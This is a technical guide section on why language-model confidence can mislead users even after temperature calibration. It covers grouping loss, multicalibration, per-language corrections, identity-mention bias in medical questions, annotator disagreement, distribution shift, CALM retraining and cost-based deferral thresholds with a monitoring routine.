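After a correction, the confidences can still mislead users even when ECE is at its noise floor. The table lists four common causes and a check for each.

| Cause | Check | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence barely ranks right answers above wrong ones | AUROC, and the error rate among the most confident answers | A different confidence score, or different training |
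| Answers with equal confidence differ in accuracy by topic, language or patient group | The signed gap in each group | A separate correction for each group |
| Single labels hide disagreement between people | Repeated labels on a sample | Fitting to the spread of labels |
| The questions or the model have changed since the fit | The signed gap on fresh labels | Refitting |

### Confidence that doesn't separate right from wrong

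In an extreme case, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on questions that require combining several passages, with a reward of 1 for each right answer. They then tested it on MedQA's medical exam questions. It got a little under 60% right, with stated confidences from 0.5 to 1. The best temperature was about 47.9, which narrowed that range to 0.50 to 0.62.

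The temperature itself means little because it depends on the cap applied to stated confidence. A stated confidence of exactly 1 must be capped below 1 before any temperature can lower it. The corrected maximum of 0.62 implies a cap of about 0.9999999999, but with a cap of 0.99, a temperature of about 10 would have produced the same maximum.

Luo and colleagues wanted to accept only answers that would be right at least 75% of the time and pass the rest to a person. No threshold on the raw confidences achieved this, since even the most confident answers were right only 66.6% of the time. The correction kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so no threshold could reach 75% afterward either.

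Suppose a model gives 160 answers a confidence of 0.99, and 104 of them are right. It gives another 40 answers a confidence of 0.90, and 23 of those are right. A temperature of 7.4 lowers the confidences to 0.65 and 0.57, which almost exactly match each group's accuracy. Suppose also that a reviewer has time to check 40 of the 200 answers.

| How the reviewer picks 40 answers | Errors caught | Error rate on the other 160 |
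|---|---|---|
| At random | About 15 | 36.5% |
| Lowest raw confidence | 17 | 35% |
| Lowest corrected confidence | 17 | 35% |
| Lowest confidence from a score that ranks better | 28 | 28% |

The reviewer checks the same 40 answers before and after the correction. The top answers seem safe to accept at their raw confidence of 0.99, but the corrected value of 0.65 shows that no threshold will reach 75%.

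Better ranking has to come from a different score or from different training. Luo and colleagues compared three training rewards, using the model's stated confidence as the score in each case. The first rewards only right answers. The second also subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. The third, their own, ranks a large batch of answers by confidence and gives higher-ranked answers larger weights. The model gains an answer's weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. In a batch of four, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, from least to most confident. The table gives results on questions like those used in training.

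| Reward | ECE | Right among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.57 | 46.0% |
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Right answers minus squared error | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 66.0% |

The model with the lowest ECE was not the best at identifying its correct answers. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for deciding which answers to accept. That is correct if the only goal is to rank answers and someone sets the threshold from labelled data. But calibration matters when the threshold is based on costs, as in the worked example at the end of this section.

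The MedQA results are only weak evidence for the ranking reward. Luo and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,272 questions and tested them on another 1,273. The ranking-trained model answered only 3.0% of the test questions on its own and got 78.9% of those right (30 out of 38). A 95% interval for that accuracy runs from roughly 64% to 89%, so the result doesn't establish that the model meets the 75% target. The model trained with the squared-error penalty fell from 81.0% (17 out of 21) on the first set to 72.2% (13 out of 18) on the second. This drop is weak evidence of a failure to generalise, because one more right answer on the second set would have met the target.

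### Groups hidden behind a good average

The refinement loss, which a map of confidence alone cannot reduce, has two parts. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, use a split that, for the Brier score, is

expected Brier score = E[(p − a)²] + E[(a − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

where p is the confidence, a is the average accuracy of all answers with that confidence, and q is the true probability of being right on the particular question. The first term is the calibration loss. The second is the *grouping loss*, which arises when answers with the same confidence have different chances of being right. The third would remain even if the model knew every q.

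In the earlier example of history and arithmetic questions, every answer had a confidence of 0.80, and accuracy was 0.65 in history and 0.95 in arithmetic. The calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the last term is 0.1375. A correction that uses the subject of each question can remove the grouping loss.

Chen and colleagues tested this on facts about people, companies and songs. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and used the consistency of its repeated answers as the measure of confidence. For the whole group, the reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. Calibration was also satisfactory for Americans and for French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. It was better for well-known people than for obscure ones.

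Yet their estimate of the grouping loss for birth dates was only 0.002, compared with a Brier score of 0.114. The estimate is a lower bound, and it averages over everyone, so it can be low even when the error for a small group is large.

The groups that matter aren't always known in advance. Chen and colleagues also find groups with a decision tree, which splits the questions by the language model's internal representation of them, and they then calibrate each group separately. This lowered both the Brier score and the grouping loss. An analyst without access to the model's internals can use ordinary features instead:

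1. Record the topic, language, length and source of each labelled question.
2. On half of the questions, fit a small decision tree that predicts the error, 1 or 0 for right or wrong minus the confidence, from these features.
3. On the other half, compute the signed gap and its standard error in each group the tree has found.
4. Fit a separate correction only where the gap is clearly larger than its standard error and the group has enough labels.

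The split into halves is essential because a tree will find groups with large gaps in pure noise.

### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* is the requirement that confidence match accuracy within every group on a chosen list, at every level of confidence. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use this measure of how far a model falls short:

multicalibration error = max over c and w of |E[c(x) · w(p) · (y − p)]|

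Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The function c selects a group of questions x, for example by equaling 1 for cardiology questions and 0 for all others. The function w selects a range of confidence in the same way. If c equals 1 for every question and w can be any function with values between −1 and 1, the measure becomes unbinned ECE.

The measure averages over all answers, including those outside the group, so it weights each group's gap by the group's share of the answers. In the history and arithmetic example, each subject has a gap of 0.15 and half the answers, so the error is 0.075. A group with a gap of 0.50 but only 1% of the answers would contribute just 0.005, so a small group's miscalibration is easier to see in its own signed gap.

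Sampling error grows slowly with the number of groups checked. For finite lists of groups and confidence ranges, it scales with √(log(2GW)/n), where G is the number of groups, W is the number of ranges and n is the number of labels. With ten ranges, going from 1 group to 20 raises it by about 40%. But this formula applies to the weighted error, and the standard error of the gap within one group still depends on the number of labels in that group.

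Futami and Ishida's main contribution is a way to check calibration within groups without ordinary labels. For example, a hospital might have a file of answers that doctors confirmed as right but no file of wrong ones, and know that 70% of all answers are right. Cardiology makes up 30% of the confirmed answers and 40% of all answers, and the average confidence in cardiology is 0.70. Right answers in cardiology therefore make up 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 of all answers, but they would make up 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 if the average confidence were accurate. Dividing the difference of 0.07 by cardiology's 0.40 share of all answers gives an overconfidence of 0.175.

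Estimating calibration error from confirmed correct answers alone works only if those answers are a fair sample of all the correct ones and the overall accuracy is known. In Futami and Ishida's experiments with two-class predictions, such estimates could track estimates from full labels, and corrections based on them could improve calibration.

### Languages

Language is one of the clearest cases where one correction doesn't suit all groups. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model families on human-translated exam questions. For Llama 3, ECE was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 over 14 other languages. Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English. The exception, Olmo 3, had an ECE of 0.287 in English and 0.272 in the other languages.

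They then fitted a single temperature to all the languages together. The table shows ECE on a separate test set, averaged over languages.

| Correction | Llama 3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| One temperature for all languages | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| Layers chosen for each language | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| Layers and a temperature for each language | 0.043 | 0.049 |

Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language, so using a single temperature for all of them improved its calibration. Llama 3 was nearly calibrated in English but mostly underconfident in other languages, and a single temperature made its calibration slightly worse.

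The last two rows use a method that reads the option probabilities from layers before the final one, where confidence in languages other than English was better calibrated. For each language, it averages the layers that were better calibrated than the final layer. Adding a temperature for each language cut Aya's ECE from 0.114 to 0.049, which is good evidence for correcting each language separately. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for separate temperatures on the final layer alone, so it's unclear how much of the total improvement depends on the earlier layers. With about 1,000 test questions per language, the noise floor is around 0.04, so the best results leave little detectable error.

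The size of Llama 3's language gap is less certain than it appears in the table. For Chinese, Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 23%, an ECE of 0.419 and a Brier score of 0.196. An ECE of 0.419 requires a calibration loss of at least 0.176, which leaves at most 0.020 of the Brier score for refinement loss, when that loss should be near 0.18. The ECE and Brier score probably come from differently scaled confidences. Aya's figures don't have this problem.

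### Questions that mention a patient's identity

Adding a single sentence to a question can also move it into a group with a different calibration error. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) inserted statements such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" into exam questions without changing the right answers. Their confidence score comes from semantic entropy and isn't a probability estimate, so the changes in the last column matter more than the values.

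| Model | Orientation mentioned | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 78.4% | 91.5 | +13.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Heterosexual | 77.0% | 91.6 | +14.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Homosexual | 75.4% | 91.4 | +16.0 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | None | 77.4% | 74.9 | −2.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Heterosexual | 74.8% | 72.9 | −1.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Homosexual | 70.2% | 69.4 | −0.8 |

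GPT-4.1-mini lost three points of accuracy without a matching fall in confidence. A correction fitted to the original questions would leave its answers about these patients overconfident by about three points, and a threshold based on that correction would accept more wrong answers. About half of this change also occurs when the added sentence says "heterosexual", so part of it comes from adding any sentence about orientation.

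OpenBioLLM lost much more accuracy, but its confidence fell almost as far. Testoni and Calixto describe the 32% rise in its Brier score as a sharp decline in calibration. Much of that rise comes from the extra errors, since the same loss of accuracy would raise the Brier score of a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer the same confidence from 0.175 to 0.209. Discrimination also fell, with AUROC dropping from 90.1% to 86.9%. The greater harm is the loss of accuracy, which correcting the model's confidence cannot repair.

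The effect also appeared with open-ended questions, where GPT-5.1's accuracy fell 3.8 points when the patient was homosexual. In one case, it replaced the correct explanation for kidney failure, liver cirrhosis, with an HIV-related disease that nothing in the question supported, and its confidence stayed high.

This check is inexpensive because it needs no new labels. An analyst can take the labelled test set, add a detail that should not affect the answer, and compare accuracy and confidence question by question. Someone with medical knowledge must confirm that the detail is irrelevant, because some identities are statistically associated with certain conditions, as Testoni and Calixto acknowledge.

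### When people disagree about the answer

A correction fitted to single labels treats each label as the only correct answer. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would choose answer A on every question in a set, and the other 40 would choose B. The majority label is always A, so a model that always answers A is scored as right every time, and fitting the temperature pushes its confidence towards 1. The squared error against the people's judgements, summed over the two options, would be 0.32 at a confidence of 1 and zero at a confidence of 0.6.

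Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured this effect on two datasets with many human labels per item. One has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small images. The other, ChaosNLI, has 100 judgements for each pair of sentences on whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the spread of human judgements, then compared how well each matched that spread on held-out items, using the Brier score.

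The temperature fitted to single labels was worse in all nine combinations of model and data, by 0.002 to 0.003 on images and by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentences. The temperature it was compared with was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Isotonic regression had the same problem. The models were very small by current standards, with 66 to 340 million parameters for language and 11 to 44 million for images. Dogah does not extend the result to larger models.

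Annotator disagreement may explain less of the sentence results than Dogah suggests, because the two temperatures were fitted to different data. One was fitted to single labels from a separate validation set, and the other to half of ChaosNLI itself, whose sentences are unusually ambiguous. The table gives ECE against the majority labels.

| Model | Source of sentences | Temperature from single labels | Temperature from the spread |
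|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SNLI | 0.091 | 0.130 |
| BERT-base | SNLI | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| BERT-large | SNLI | 0.155 | 0.060 |
| DistilBERT | MNLI | 0.241 | 0.041 |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 0.204 | 0.054 |
| BERT-large | MNLI | 0.149 | 0.054 |

If disagreement were the only difference, the temperature fitted to single labels should normally do better when scored against the majority label. It did worse in five of the six cases, so much of the gap seems to come from using a temperature on harder questions than those it was fitted to. A cleaner test would fit both temperatures on the same items.

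The right calibration target depends on how the confidence will be used. A user who wants to predict the recorded answer should fit to the recorded answers. A doctor who wants to know how likely a colleague is to agree needs several labels per case. Collecting five opinions on each of 100 questions is enough to show whether disagreement is common. If it is, the analyst can fit the temperature to the share of people who chose each option instead of to a single correct answer.

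### A temperature fitted on different questions

A fitted temperature works on new data if the model's logits reflect the change in difficulty. In an earlier example, the gap between two logits was 3, accuracy was 80% and the best temperature was 2.16. Suppose accuracy on new questions is 65%. If the average gap has fallen to 1.34, the old temperature gives a confidence of 0.65, which matches the accuracy. If the gap is still 3, the old temperature gives 0.80, which is 15 percentage points too high, and the best temperature is now 4.85.

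In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the correction holds on new data, using four post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, and another on multiple-choice exam questions, then tested both on exam questions.

| Model | ECE, no correction | T from Alpaca | ECE | T from exam questions | ECE |
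|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.53 | 0.251 | 2.18 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.85 | 0.095 | 1.42 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.112 | 1.48 | 0.061 | 1.98 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 2.00 | 0.274 | 6.44 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca worsened calibration for two models and improved it for two, and average ECE stayed at 0.17. It raised Llama's and Vicuna's confidence in answers where they were already overconfident. The temperature fitted on matching questions cut average ECE to 0.04.

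This is a severe test, because Alpaca differs from the exam in format as well as subject. Milder changes do less damage. Separate temperatures still helped 21 of 33 versions of Laya on a dataset left out of the fit, although Shen's thresholds for small models exceeded their error budgets on a new question set. These results suggest that a temperature fitted on similar questions may be a reasonable starting point, but that checking whether it works requires labels from the new questions.

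### Retraining the model instead

Jin and colleagues argue that a temperature is tied to the data it was fitted on, and that it's better to train the model to be calibrated everywhere. Their method, CALM, has two parts. The first fine-tunes the model on labelled data by minimising log loss. The second gives every token in the vocabulary its own slope and offset, and adjusts them to make the model's probabilities on held-out inputs as even as possible. The two parts constrain each other, so evening out the probabilities should not ruin the answers.

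The second part uses no labels, so it cannot measure how much confidence is justified. It assumes the model is overconfident and only lowers its confidence. The table gives the same four models' average ECE on exam questions, which started at 0.171. Calibration-aware fine-tuning is an earlier method that adds a calibration term to the training loss.

| Method | Fitted or trained on Alpaca | Fitted or trained on exam questions |
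|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.170 | 0.042 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.183 | 0.241 |
| CALM | 0.078 | 0.138 |

CALM did much better than a temperature when the training data came from elsewhere, and much worse when matching labels were available. But several details weaken the first result:

- CALM lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. A version with one slope and one offset for all tokens kept the accuracy but left an ECE of 0.314.
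- Results varied between training runs. Over three runs, Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121, whereas the main comparison used a run with 0.082.
- Jin and colleagues chose the learning rates for each model by the lowest ECE. The ECE they list for the chosen settings equals the final test result, so the exam questions seem to have guided the choice.

Anyone with enough labelled exam questions to choose those settings could instead use the questions to fit a temperature, which would give better calibration with no loss of accuracy. Fitting a temperature takes less than a minute, while training CALM takes about two hours on one high-end graphics processor.

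Jin and colleagues also trained CALM on one set of free-text questions and tested it on another. The average ECE was 0.067 with CALM and 0.085 for the original models. The test used 300 questions, and if the answers fill ten bins evenly, the noise floor is about 0.06, so this difference is not convincing. The comparison did not include temperature scaling.

Rewards for calibration also work less well on unfamiliar questions. The model that Luo and colleagues trained with the squared-error penalty had an ECE of 0.05 on questions like its training data and 0.23 on six other datasets, which was still better than the original model's 0.40. Training can therefore reduce the starting error on new questions, but the model still has to be checked against fresh labels and probably needs a new temperature.

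### When to refit

| Change | Response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Refit | Further training can change confidence far more than accuracy |
| New prompt or chat template | Refit | The best temperature can move a long way without any change to the model |
| New scoring rule | Refit | Averaging over a label's tokens already acts much like a temperature |
| Quantization | Check, then refit if the gap has moved | It barely changed the best temperature on PubMed abstracts |
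| New mix of questions | Check each type, or refit | Types that need opposite corrections may have a new balance |

A fixed set of about 200 labelled questions helps with the first four. The analyst reruns it after every change, and on a schedule if the provider can update the model without notice. Reusing the same questions makes the comparison precise, but it can't reveal a change in what users ask.

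### A deferral threshold and a routine for monitoring it

Suppose it costs $2 to have a person check an answer, and an undetected error costs $20. If the person catches every error, checking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 20 is greater than 2, which means when the confidence p is below 0.90. In general,

threshold = 1 − cost of a check / cost of an error

This rule needs calibrated confidences. If a model gives 0.99 confidence to answers that are right 65% of the time, the rule would accept those answers, saving $2 on each but losing an expected $7 to errors.

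Many organisations have an error limit instead of known costs. Suppose that at most 8% of the answers accepted without a check may be wrong, and the analyst has 1,000 labelled answers that were not used to fit the correction. The last column gives an upper bound on the true error rate, using the Clopper–Pearson method from Shen's study with five thresholds chosen in advance.

| Accept if corrected confidence is at least | Answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
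|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 55 | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 115 | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 170 | 17.0% | 19.9% |

Luo and colleagues' rule is to take the lowest threshold whose observed accuracy meets the target, which would be 0.80 here. That leaves almost no room for chance, and the true error rate could easily be above 8%. The lowest threshold whose upper bound is within the limit is 0.90. The model then answers half of the questions on its own, with about 5% errors, and a person handles the rest. The bound holds only while new questions resemble the 1,000 labelled ones, so the threshold needs monitoring:

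1. Every day, track the distribution of confidences, the share of answers above the threshold and the mix of question types. This needs no labels, but it misses the most dangerous change, in which accuracy falls and confidence doesn't.
2. Every week, have a person check 100 accepted answers chosen at random. The answers that people already review don't replace this sample, because all of them have confidences below 0.90.
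3. Raise an alarm at 11 or more errors. If the true error rate is still 5%, this happens by chance in about 1% of weeks. If it has risen to 10%, the alarm goes off in about 42% of weeks, and at 15% in about 90%.
4. Every four weeks, pool the 400 checked answers and compute the signed gap, overall and for the groups chosen in advance. At 5% errors, the overall gap has a standard error of about 0.011. Small groups need extra samples.
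5. After an alarm, send all answers to a person or raise the threshold, then look for a change in the model, prompt or questions.
6. Label at least 100 to 200 new answers from the full range of confidence and refit the correction. Keep the new version only if it beats the old one on log loss under cross-fitting.
7. Set the threshold again on labelled answers that the refit did not use. With an 8% limit and five candidate thresholds, even a set of accepted answers without a single error must contain at least 56 answers to pass, and one with 5% errors needs about 440.
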